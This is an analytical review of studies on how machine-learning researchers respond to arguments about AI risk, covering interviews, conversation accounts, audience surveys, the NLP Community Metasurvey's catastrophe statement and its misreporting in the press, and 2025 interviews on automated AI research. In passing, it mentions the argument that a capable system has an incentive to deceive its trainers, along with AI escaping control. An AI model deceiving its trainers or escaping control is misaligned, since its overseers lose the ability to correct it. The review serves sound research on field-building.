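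In the first of two answers, Gates pointed to the talk about the interviews, which covered researchers' reasons for disagreeing, and promised a fuller analysis soon. This is a good defense of Gates's work as a whole, because the interviews recorded objections in detail and the analysis later appeared. But the pilot still has a problem, because a low rating for Carlsmith could mean either that he had explained a good argument badly or that readers had noticed a weak one. Gates and Burns responded to the ratings by asking for different kinds of texts, which is the right remedy only if the explanation was at fault.

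Gates's second answer was that AI researchers and effective altruists have different goals. Gates wrote that even if the risk is high, working on AI is probably still rational for someone with a selfish worldview. That could explain why a person who accepts the arguments doesn't work on safety. It doesn't explain why a person would think the arguments are wrong, unless their career also affects what they believe. In that case, people who work on AI safety have a similar incentive to believe the risk is high.

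A group that tests texts for persuasiveness will also pick a misleading one if it convinces more readers, and if the group keeps only its most successful arguments, it may lose track of whether they are true. Gentler introductions can be honest, since teachers often start with the least controversial part of a subject and leave students to judge the rest. But they can have an unwanted result even when every sentence is true. The commenter who noticed the low ratings for Cotra and Carlsmith worried that researchers won over by softer texts might end up working on problems with little bearing on existential risk.

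Gates and Burns could reduce the danger by testing understanding as well as approval. They could ask readers to restate the argument and identify its weakest step, then have both a supporter and a skeptic grade the answers. If readers of Carlsmith understood him well and still disagreed, a simpler or more technical version of his talk probably wouldn't change their minds, and their objections would deserve an answer.

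## What put researchers off in conversation, and what effects lasted

Unlike an essayist, a speaker can change approach when the audience starts losing interest. Hobbhahn practiced this for several years as a master's and then a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany. By October 2022 he had discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics. Most were PhD students, and most of those students came from Europe. The range is wide because he counted short chats, group meetings and invited talks as well as long conversations. He also took an introductory poster to two gatherings of machine learning PhD students, with roughly 150 and 200 participants.

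His account is one person's recollection. He published no transcripts or tallies, judged for himself how well each conversation went, and had no comparison group that heard a different opening. He thought his conversations had become much more fruitful over about three years, but said this might be because he had become more senior or because language models had improved. He added that he might just have lowered his standards.

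### What put people off and what interested them

When Hobbhahn opened with existential risk, people took him less seriously. Some thought he was posturing. Others suspected a "Pascal's mugging," an argument that demands action because of a tiny chance of an enormous harm. He sympathized. He is skeptical of claims that nuclear power plants or fertilizer will end civilization, mostly because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. If academics balked for the same reason, the order of the argument matters, because someone who has already heard how a system might escape control has a mechanism in mind when extinction comes up. Many of his conversations reached existential risk, but only after about 30 minutes.

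Tone and predicted dates also mattered. In the comments under his post, Hobbhahn thought it was clearly more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction but experts are highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die." A commenter proposed telling academics to stop making 20-year plans because the world might not last until 2040. Hobbhahn replied that most people will think you're crazy if you talk about AGI arriving soon.

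Technical openings drew more interest. He might begin with the fact that nobody can see why a neural network gives the answer it does, or with the unforeseen side effects of giving a powerful system a task in the real world. He might also argue that a system capable enough to understand that it is in training has an incentive to deceive its trainers, which let him come close to the instrumental incentives argument without mentioning AGI or extinction. Often he only had to ask people to consider how good GPT-3 was, how fast such models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or controlled them.

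One commenter objected that leaving out existential risk would let misunderstandings persist, such as the belief that AI safety is about self-driving cars. A listener can also agree that networks need to be easier to interpret without accepting any argument for catastrophe. Someone asked Hobbhahn whether he had persuaded people that the existential risk was more than negligible. He answered, "Probably not in the first conversation," but said several people had come to find it more plausible over time. His technical openings seem to have made people willing to listen longer, but his account gives much less evidence about whether they changed people's estimates of the risk.

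He tried at first to convince people, but came to think this was a mistake. Hardly anyone changes career after one conversation, so most of his conversations felt like failures. He was also less willing to engage with criticism while he treated his own view as settled. He thought listeners felt as if they were talking to a Jehovah's Witness or someone selling fake Gucci bags. Later he explained why some people worry about AI and let listeners draw their own conclusions, and he found this worked much better. Gates often argued with doubters and still got replies from nearly all of them months later, so pushing back doesn't always alienate people, at least when they have agreed to a paid interview.

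Hobbhahn also found that PhD students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even ones that hadn't been peer reviewed. This may be partly because papers define their terms and cite work that academics know. One of the three texts he recommends sending, *AGI safety from first principles*, appeared on an online forum, so the format can't be decisive.

Most of his listeners, like many of Gates's interviewees, worried more about deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, than about accidents. The dismissive listeners told him that AI is just a tool, that people have solved big problems before, that the technology is mostly hype, or that progress is slow enough to leave time for fixes. He thought most of these answers came from "vibes rather than sophisticated responses," though he admitted to being heavily biased. Gates heard similar objections, and some interviewees,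 such as the computational neuroscientist, had careful reasons for them. People may explain their views more briefly and less well beside a poster than in an hour-long interview.

Whether existential risk is a bad opening may depend on the listener's politics. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, mostly in the behavioral and biological sciences, reported that left-leaning academics responded to algorithmic bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship and military misuse, and conservatives to existential risk, because they tend to see civilization as fragile.

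In a later comment, probably from late 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that he had spoken to few academics over the previous year but to more and more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and that people in general seemed much more receptive. He said that building something smarter than people without knowing how to control it turns out to be "quite intuitively scary." Most people still didn't change what they did, he said, and probably fewer than one in ten changed it in a meaningful way. Because his audience had changed, we can't tell from the comment whether academics had become easier to persuade.

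### Where his account conflicts with other studies

Hobbhahn wrote that detailed arguments about how deep learning could go wrong, like those of Ajeya Cotra or Richard Ngo, usually worked well. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Cotra's essay came seventh of eight texts. These results may be compatible, because Hobbhahn was comparing her kind of argument with an opening about extinction, while participants in the reading pilot were comparing her essay with texts by Steinhardt and others.

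He doesn't say which of Cotra's texts he had in mind, and it may not have been the essay in the pilot. He also presented the argument in person, so he could skip what a listener already knew and answer questions, while the pilot's readers had only the essay. Someone could test whether this difference mattered by randomly assigning researchers to read Cotra's essay, hear the same argument from a person, or read a different introduction, and then asking them all the same questions. If Cotra's argument did well only in conversation, the pilot's low rating would reflect the format more than the argument.

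The findings on seniority also conflict. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had talked to only a handful of professors and some of them were intrigued. He suggested that senior researchers were dismissive because their status depends on their existing field, he was junior to them, and they had seen many waves of hype collapse. The AI Impacts data in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also showed more concern among researchers with five years of experience or less. But Gates (2023) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that interviewees who expected AGI sooner tended to have higher h-indices, as did those who accepted both risk arguments.

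A researcher can have a high h-index without having a senior job. Only three of Gates's interviewees were full professors, so the comparison is mostly between well-cited and less-cited people at lower ranks. The link between h-index and expected AGI dates was also weak, and a few highly cited people could produce it. The highest h-index after the analysts removed one outlier was 87, and the average was about 14.5. The analysts classified 19 people as expecting AGI within 50 years, and one person with an h-index of 87 would raise the average of a group that size by almost 4 points.

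This can't be the whole explanation, because interviewees who had started their PhDs earlier were also slightly more likely to expect AGI at some point (a rank correlation of 0.24). Gates may have reached unusually receptive senior researchers. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it wouldn't have put off people who dislike the subject, but a professor who gives a stranger an hour is probably more open-minded than most. Gates was also a postdoc at Stanford, while Hobbhahn was a PhD student during many of the conversations with senior people.

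The two accounts do agree that researchers' reactions depended on how they expected AI to develop. When a commenter asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, Hobbhahn said it depended strongly on whether they thought AI would be transformative in the near term. Gates found that expecting AGI was close to a prerequisite for concern about the risk. Hobbhahn and Gates may therefore have met different proportions of senior people who expected rapid progress. To find out, one interviewer could invite equal numbers of PhD students and full professors from the same subfields, record who declined, and analyze rank and citations separately.

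### Five to six months after the interviews

Of the 86 people in the academic study, 82 answered the follow-up email from Gates. Forty-two (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. If the four people who didn't reply had all answered no, the shares would still have been 49 and 14 percent.

Both questions were yes-or-no, and Gates didn't ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. The table compares people who accepted each argument during the interview with everyone else, including the few who gave no answer about that argument.

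| Answer during the interview | People who replied | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted the instrumental incentives argument | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |

Half of the 51 percent who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs had never accepted the alignment argument, so that figure can't be the share Gates persuaded. Some may have found new reasons to disagree or kept thinking about the subject. The results for new actions point in opposite directions for the two arguments, but with only 12 actions, that could easily be chance.

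A control group would have shown how many people would have changed anyway. Developers released several large models in April and May 2022, and some interviewees would probably have revised their opinions of AI that spring without talking to Gates. To answer the email, interviewees had to judge how much of the change was due to the interview, which is hard to do months later. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since the person asking had interviewed and paid them.

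Gates could have solved most of this by interviewing half of the volunteers right away and the other half six months later. Just before the second round, both halves would have answered the same questions about their beliefs and recent work, and any difference beyond chance would have been due to the interviews. The study would have had to be larger, though. If 15 percent of the interviewed group and 5 percent of the waiting group had done something new about AI safety, Gates would have needed about 140 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

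### Interest in alignment research

Of the 55 people with an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Three others already worked on alignment. All three were academics who expected AGI within 50 years and accepted both risk arguments.

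Another 35 people said no or pointed to work they were already doing on the safety of existing systems. Those who weren't interested often said the problem wasn't theirs to address, because they had other priorities, skills or jobs. Some wanted examples of the danger in current systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of research to be a good fit.

Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to people's interest in working on alignment. Among those with clear answers to both questions, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument (32 percent) were interested or already doing such work, compared with 4 of the 13 who never accepted it (31 percent). Gates tended not to ask doubters about alignment work, so those 13 were probably more receptive than other doubters. Still, most of the 37 who accepted the argument were not interested. None of those who said AGI would never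 come were interested.

Gates suspected that people took the question as a practical one, about whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their own research and fit their idea of alignment, and so recommended offering researchers concrete problems related to their existing work. Hobbhahn had come to the same conclusion, and suggested reward design to people in reinforcement learning and interpretability to people who worked on neural networks. But he noticed that some academics preferred to redescribe their existing work as safety research, and he admitted that he had done this himself. His listeners also knew that moving into safety could mean fewer publications and less respect from colleagues. Some researchers interviewed in 2025 also reported professional risks.

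The people who said they were interested weren't more likely to act. Of those 13, 11 answered the follow-up and none reported a new action at work, compared with 7 of the 28 people in the "no" group who answered. This difference may be chance, because all seven actions would fall in the "no" group about 8 percent of the time even if interest made no difference. Gates suggested that a new action could be getting a colleague involved, which a person can do without changing their own research. Either way, the number of interested people is a poor guide to how many would move into the field.

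### Predicting who would respond

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict how well a conversation would go. University ranking, h-index and subfield somewhat predicted who would accept the arguments, but predicted little about who would change their mind. When interviewees expected AGI and whether they accepted the risk arguments did not predict lasting effects.

The best predictor of lasting effects was whether interviewees said, at the end of the conversation, that they had changed their mind on anything. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). None of those who said no reported a new action at work, but 37 percent of them did report a lasting effect on their beliefs.

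Gates took this to mean that asking people whether they have changed their mind is a useful test. The answer may partly measure agreeableness, because someone who says yes to please an interviewer in March may do the same by email in July. It also comes too late to help decide whom to invite. A few characteristics that an interviewer could learn earlier correlated weakly with the answer. NLP researchers were less likely to report a change of mind (a rank correlation of −0.31). So were people who didn't expect AGI (the correlation between expecting it and reporting a change was 0.24) and women, though only eight women took part. Gates concluded that these data couldn't be used to predict how flexible a particular person's beliefs would be.

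### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares measured changes of mind more directly by asking their Harvard audience the same questions before and after the event in March 2026. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 45 worked outside academia, about half of them in scientific fields, and 13 were retired.

The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the average rose by about 6 percentage points. The median could only move in jumps because people chose from ranges, and the middle answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The share who placed the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent.

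Participants also said, before and after hearing Soares, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement had little room to rise, going from 93 to 96 percent, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. In a 2024 survey with the same wording, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed, so Soares's audience was far from typical even of the university.

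At Harvard, people who knew less about the risk arguments beforehand raised their estimates more (the rank correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38). Gates found almost no such pattern in the interviews, with a correlation of −0.06 between having heard of AI safety and reporting a change of mind. Differences in measurement could explain this. Kestin and Soares distinguished five levels of familiarity and compared two answers from each person. Gates recorded only whether people had heard of AI safety and whether they said they had changed their mind, and tended not to ask the least receptive people the second question.

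Neither study shows how long a measured change in belief lasts. Gates followed up with people months later but never asked them for a numerical estimate of the risk, either in conversation or by email. Kestin and Soares collected numerical estimates but no names or addresses, so they could not check later whether the same people's estimates had stayed higher.

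## The NLP Community Metasurvey and its question about catastrophe

Unlike Gates, Field and Soares, who all presented people with a case for AI risk and studied their reactions, Michael and colleagues surveyed opinions without presenting a case. In May and June 2022 they asked NLP researchers to agree or disagree with 32 short statements about their field, and 36 percent agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. News sites repeated the figure widely, usually without the word "plausible." But respondents read the statement in very different ways, so the 36 percent can't be the share who accepted the argument that Gates presented.

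### Who answered, and on what scale

Michael and colleagues wanted the opinions of active researchers, whom they defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. They emailed the society's members, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and handed out flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin. They also sent personal invitations to prolific authors from a list of 568, and promised to give $10 to charity for each completed survey.

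Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 (68 percent) met the publication criterion, and the published results cover only them. The team counted 6,323 people who met the criterion, so about 5 percent of the target group took part. Nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw an invitation, so the 5 percent isn't a response rate in the usual sense.

Most respondents were academics (73 percent), and 41 percent were faculty or senior managers, so the group was more senior than Gates's interviewees. Fifty-eight percent lived in the United States and 8 percent in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 35 and 26 percent of ACL members. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter (37 percent), and about three-quarters used Twitter to follow NLP research. Michael and colleagues considered this a likely source of bias. People who follow public arguments about AGI may well have stronger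 opinions about it than colleagues who don't.

The team did not weight the answers to correct for these imbalances. Weighting would have counted each of the roughly 26 respondents from the Asia-Pacific region as more than three people. If those 26 were unusual, which is likely for people who answered a survey promoted mainly through American networks, weighting would have magnified the error. The team also had no exact demographic figures for the target group, only for ACL members in general. A random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for the catastrophe statement, but that margin doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer.

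The 36 percent combines people who chose "agree" with people who chose "weakly agree," so it may include some who only just leaned that way. Most of the agreement with another statement was weak. Thirty percent expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7 percent chose plain "agree." The percentages also leave out people who didn't take a side. These people made up less than 20 percent of respondents for every statement, so the 36 percent corresponds to between 29 and 36 percent of the whole sample.

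### What the sentence claims

The catastrophe statement is about "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems." Respondents who agreed with it were accepting as "plausible" that such decisions could lead, this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war."

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that readers can take "plausible" to mean anything from possible to likely. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results by one of the team, suggested that some people would call a 1 percent chance plausible and others would use the word for anything not completely impossible. If everyone meant a chance of at least 1 percent, then 36 percent of respondents put the risk at 1 percent or higher, but if everyone meant "more likely than not," then 36 percent expected a catastrophe. People probably used different thresholds, so two respondents with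 the same estimate may have given opposite answers. The 36 percent figure can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, let alone of extinction.

The commenter recommended using the same wording throughout, since other statements used "will" or "is likely." The team member replied that much of the variation came from the pilot studies, where participants had pushed for statements that people would see as controversial. That helped the team find disagreements but made answers to different statements harder to compare.

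The phrase "decisions made by" seems to exclude cases where a person uses AI to design a weapon, because the person makes the decision. On that reading, the statement leaves out misuse, which worried many of Gates's interviewees more than misaligned AGI did. Some respondents objected to the phrase, saying that AI systems don't make decisions because people choose the training data, the design, the tests and where a system is used. Someone with this view might reject the statement even if they think AI is very dangerous. They might also accept it and count those human choices as part of what the AI "decides," in which case the statement would cover careless or malicious use.

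"AI or machine learning systems" covers simple programs as well as AGI, and the comments show that some respondents had simple programs in mind. Some thought it ridiculous that AI could cause a nuclear war, because nobody would give it the "big red button." Others thought that a system supplying only a minor warning sign could cause one by making a mistake at a tense enough moment. The forum post also mentions weapons launches caused by a system failing on data unlike its training data. For example, a program trained on ordinary radar signals might classify a rare weather pattern as an incoming missile, and officers with a few minutes to decide might believe it.

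Such a program has no goals and no reason to resist being switched off. A respondent thinking of this kind of accident could agree with the statement and still reject both the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument. Better testing would help prevent such accidents, as would keeping these programs out of warning systems, and neither requires knowing how to control a system more capable than its makers.

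These respondents all discussed an actual nuclear war, though the statement uses nuclear war only as a measure of severity. Someone who noticed this might have thought of a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship instead. Michael and colleagues could have separated these readings by asking everyone who agreed to describe a scenario and estimate its probability.

The phrase "at least as bad as" sets a high bar, and some respondents said they would have agreed with a less extreme statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 percent underestimates how many were seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI. That is probably right for negative effects in general. It is less clear for catastrophe, because some worried people disagreed on account of the severe comparison, while others who thought the chance was tiny could still agree that it was "plausible."

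How much a respondent is agreeing to also depends on what they believe about nuclear war. Someone who thinks it would kill hundreds of millions but leave survivors able to rebuild is agreeing to much less than someone who thinks it would end humanity. Michael and colleagues suspected that such comparisons were too far from people's usual thinking to produce well-calibrated answers, and that some respondents answered an easier question instead, such as whether AI will soon make the world very strange. They told respondents to expect the survey to take about 20 minutes, which allows less than 20 seconds per answer for 32 statements and a prediction about each.

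The phrase "this century" makes the statement easier to accept. In 2022, the century had 78 years left, so a person who expected AGI around 2090 could agree. The NLP researchers Gates interviewed tended to expect AGI late and doubt the alignment argument, but even they could have agreed without changing their minds about either.

### Women and underrepresented minorities

Michael and colleagues found that 46 percent of women agreed with the catastrophe statement, as did 53 percent of people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP. By rough calculation, about 33 percent of respondents who were not women agreed, and about 30 percent of those who were not in a minority group. The sample included 81 women and 85 minority respondents, and some people probably belonged to both groups, so the two results may partly overlap. Both differences were statistically significant,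 but the rank correlation between minority status and agreement was only 0.19, so minority status only weakly predicts a person's answer.

Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents were more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because technology had already harmed their groups disproportionately. Women were also more likely than men to call it unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse (74 percent versus 53 percent) and to see the carbon footprint of large models as a major concern (78 percent versus 51 percent). The extra agreement on catastrophe may therefore reflect a general concern about harm from technology, not necessarily a fear that a machine will escape control. One commenter on the forum post found the difference less surprising after considering how many kinds of catastrophe respondents might have had in mind.

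### What else the respondents believed

The same part of the survey had three other statements. Fifty-eight percent agreed that NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand how AGI might develop and what its benefits and risks are. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Seventy-three percent agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

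Michael and colleagues told respondents to interpret "AGI" the way they thought the community should use it. Two people with the same opinion of GPT-3 could therefore answer differently if one took AGI to mean software that can do most office work and the other took it to mean a humanlike mind.

Respondents who agreed with one of the first two statements tended to agree with the other. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74 percent also saw recent progress toward it, compared with 37 percent of those who didn't. Combining these figures with the 58 percent gives the approximate share of respondents who held each pair of views.

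| | Recent models are significant steps toward AGI | Recent models are not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers | 43% | 15% |
| AGI should not be a priority | 16% | 26% |

Nearly a third of respondents therefore accepted one statement and rejected the other. Those who saw progress but didn't want AGI to be a priority may have thought it was still far off, or that others should study it. Those who didn't see progress but wanted AGI to be a priority may have wanted the field to study it early, or to deal with exaggerated claims about it.

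Twenty-three percent of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society but did not think AGI should be a priority. They made up more than half of those who rejected AGI as a priority. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers can discuss the large-scale effects of their work without first settling the debate about AGI.

Most of the people who thought a catastrophe was plausible also thought well of their field. Eighty-seven percent of respondents expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. Of these optimists, 32 percent agreed with the catastrophe statement, compared with 60 percent of the pessimists. But there were so many more optimists that they made up nearly four-fifths of those who agreed:

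(0.87 × 0.32) / (0.87 × 0.32 + 0.13 × 0.60) ≈ 0.78

The product in the numerator is about 28 percent, but Michael and colleagues report that 23 percent of respondents held both views. The 23 percent may be a share of all 327 respondents, including those who didn't take a side on one of the statements.

In the August 2022 preprint, Michael and colleagues suggested that such people might expect benefits large enough to outweigh a threat to civilization. The published version adds a simpler explanation, that many who called a catastrophe plausible did not think it likely. Respondents might also have distinguished between NLP and the rest of AI. The statement about benefits concerned NLP research, while the one about catastrophe covered all machine learning, so a person who was pleased with translation software and afraid of autonomous weapons could agree with both.

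Michael and colleagues also used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find groups of answers that varied together. The catastrophe statement was among the five answers most strongly associated with a pattern they labeled "Deep Learning Pessimism," along with the opinions that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and that research on explaining how models work is on the wrong track. It was not among the top five for "Concern about Fast Progress," a pattern that combined the views that AGI is a priority and that there has been recent progress toward it.

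This fits the comments about accidents. A researcher who thinks the field builds unreliable systems that nobody understands has reason to fear a disastrous mistake, whether or not those systems are close to AGI. The evidence is limited, because each pattern explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers, and respondents who agreed with the statement about catastrophe were also more likely to agree with the AGI statements. Still, it is another reason not to assume that the 36 percent expect highly capable AI to escape control.

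### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The clearest example of how the meta-questions work is the statement that scaling up existing techniques, with computing power and data that could exist this century, "will be sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem" in NLP.

Respondents first said whether they agreed. At the end of that part of the survey, they predicted what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree, choosing from five ranges: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent. The analysts then replaced each range with its midpoint and took the average:

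predicted share = 10*f*₁ + 30*f*₂ + 50*f*₃ + 70*f*₄ + 90*f*₅

where *f*₁ is the fraction of people who chose the lowest range, *f*₂ the fraction who chose the next one, and so on. If the fractions were 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, for example, the predicted share would be 47 percent. That is the average the analysts actually found for this statement, though the fractions here are invented. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed with it. The gap of 30 points was the largest in the survey.

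| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
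| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 71% | 87% |

Michael and colleagues think the most outspoken people in public discussion may have misled others about scaling. In mid-2022, a large majority of researchers doubted that bigger models were enough, but they might easily have felt outnumbered. Many of them still saw the models as progress, since 57 percent of respondents called them significant steps toward AGI.

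The gap has other possible explanations. People who have no idea what their colleagues think may choose the middle range, which pulls the average toward 50 percent. A prediction of 47 percent could therefore come from widespread ignorance as well as from a common belief that scaling was popular. The team also suggests that people may have expected more respondents from industry, where support for scaling may be stronger. Finally, respondents were predicting the views of the whole target group, not of the 5 percent who answered, but this would explain the entire gap only if support for scaling were almost three times as common in the whole group as among the respondents.

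For the two statements about AGI, the average predictions were within two percentage points of the actual results. Michael and colleagues call AGI a "known controversy" and advise researchers not to take either side for granted when writing for a broad NLP audience. The advice is sensible, but the accurate averages are less impressive than they look, because someone who chose 40–60 percent out of ignorance would also have been right. Across the survey, individual predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and the people who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

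The prediction for catastrophe is better evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, because the average of 37 percent is well below the middle. They seem to have known that the view was in the minority but not rare. Hobbhahn found that some academics took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk, possibly because they thought hardly anyone in their field shared the concern. The NLP results are evidence against this explanation, at least for catastrophe as the survey loosely defined it. They don't show what respondents thought their colleagues believed about misaligned AGI, because the survey had no question about that.

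Respondents underestimated by 16 points both the share of colleagues who expected great social change and the share who thought the field would do good. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate. If so, that debate makes NLP researchers seem more pessimistic than they were in the survey.

Some forecasters use gaps like these to choose between answers. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted, on the theory that a well-informed minority may know something others don't. Here it would favor the claim that AI could transform society and reject the claim that scaling is sufficient. It would give almost no guidance on catastrophe, where the gap is one point. Michael and colleagues warn that the rule has had mixed results with predictions about the future, and they don't treat its answers as true.

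### How the 36 percent traveled

The first news reports appeared a few weeks after the preprint. Lifeboat Foundation's *A third of scientists working on AI* (2022), a repost of a *New Scientist* article from September, says that 36 percent of AI researchers believe AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. IFLScience also described the respondents as AI researchers in general, although Michael and colleagues had surveyed only NLP researchers. Both reports kept the word "could" from the survey question but left out "plausible."

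The figure reached a wider audience in April 2023, when Stanford HAI included it in its 2023 AI Index. Many reports then used the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe," which also appears in the paper in a short chart label, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe." Michael and colleagues note that respondents saw only the full statements. The label omits "plausible" and "this century," so news readers saw a stronger claim than the one respondents were asked about.

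Several outlets also misattributed the survey. Futurism and a *Fortune* article, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023), reported that Stanford had conducted it. Fox News correctly attributed the survey to researchers from three universities and its answers to the NLP community.

Each restatement described the respondents' attitude slightly differently. Common Dreams reported that 36 percent "worry" about such a catastrophe. Bove wrote that many experts expected AI to be a turning point for society, but that 36 percent "don't mean that as a positive" and were issuing a warning. In the survey, most of the 36 percent expected NLP research to do more good than harm, which is almost the reverse. Bove also wrote that 57 percent thought research was already moving on from generative AI to creating AGI, whereas the survey found that they saw steps toward AGI.

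The Jerusalem Post took the comparison literally and asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe, then noted that the survey didn't exactly explain it. IT-Online changed the statement the most. Using figures presented by the company Atlas VPN, it reported that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of disaster could agree with the original statement but would have to reject IT-Online's version.

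Even Samuel Bowman, who co-authored the survey, described the result as 36 percent of 480 researchers in a passage that Bausch (2023) quoted on his weblog. The published figure covers only the 327 who met the publication criterion. This discrepancy matters much less than changing "could" to "will," but it makes the sample of active NLP authors sound almost 50 percent larger than it was.

IEEE Spectrum (2023) described the respondents correctly but reported that 73 percent "expect" AI to bring revolutionary social change soon. The survey statement was only that AI could plausibly do so within the century. The article also quoted Ray Perrault, co-director of the AI Index steering committee, who pointed out that the numbers were already about a year old. He wanted new ones because of what had since happened with large language models, and called the result "something that needs to be followed."

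Neither version of the paper mentions a second round of the survey. The published version, from July 2023, reports only the 2022 answers, though Michael and colleagues note there that GPT-4 may have changed people's views. The 36 percent therefore measures opinion from before ChatGPT, and later articles that quote it in the present tense give readers an old result.

To measure change, a new survey would need to keep the original sentence, with its ambiguities, and reach similar people, which would be hard if the team again relied heavily on Twitter. Even with another 327 random respondents, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if agreement had moved by about 10 percentage points. Michael and colleagues have a better option because they let respondents leave an email address for follow-up. They could ask those people the same questions again to see who had changed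 their mind, and add a question about scenarios to find out what kind of catastrophe people meant.

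## Interviews at AI companies and universities in 2025

Michael and colleagues let respondents decide what kind of catastrophe to consider. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked researchers about one specific scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

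### Who took part and what they heard

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14 percent) agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" and contacting authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or argued for or against an intelligence explosion. Eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR on subjects such as code generation and self-improving models. The other ten came through professional connections or recommendations from earlier participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

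Seven participants worked at companies labelled "frontier" in the study (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities (three professors, a postdoc and five PhD students). Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Academics made up about a third of the group, compared with two-thirds in Field's earlier survey.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and participants heard a definition of each key term when it first came up. The definition of an intelligence explosion required it to become self-sustaining, but the definition of research-automating AI was much looser, covering any system "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models." Field and colleagues chose this over a stricter definition, under which AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, to avoid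 steering participants toward one scenario. But a good coding assistant might meet the looser definition, so two participants who were equally worried about automated research may have been worried about very different systems.

Some of the questions also invited particular answers. The interviewer asked whether automated research might be "significantly amplifying other risks," and 18 transcripts contain the view that it would make every other risk worse. When discussing an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked whether participants were "skeptical of parts," and 16 expressed doubts, some probably because of this wording. Neither count measures how many people would have raised the point unprompted.

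Field devised the tags after conducting and reading the interviews, and applied them himself. Nobody tagged the transcripts a second time to check his judgments. For the charts of participants' overall positions, he and his colleagues had the language model Claude classify each transcript separately. Their published example prompt includes the type of organization the participant worked for. This could have led Claude to classify company researchers' vaguer answers as more confident about automation. Field and his colleagues could easily repeat the classification without that information to see whether the differences between groups remain.

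### What the participants expected and feared

Seventeen participants described a similar path to automation, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually run whole projects alone. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an article about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people with a clear view expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, while the other nine expected major obstacles.

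The most common concern was a general one, that faster AI progress would make other dangers worse. The next most common, raised in 17 transcripts, was that AI would develop faster than institutions could understand or regulate it. Six participants feared that the first company or country to automate research would gain a lead nobody could close, and six worried about people losing their jobs or their relevance. Three mentioned commercial pressure to use the systems before they were safe.

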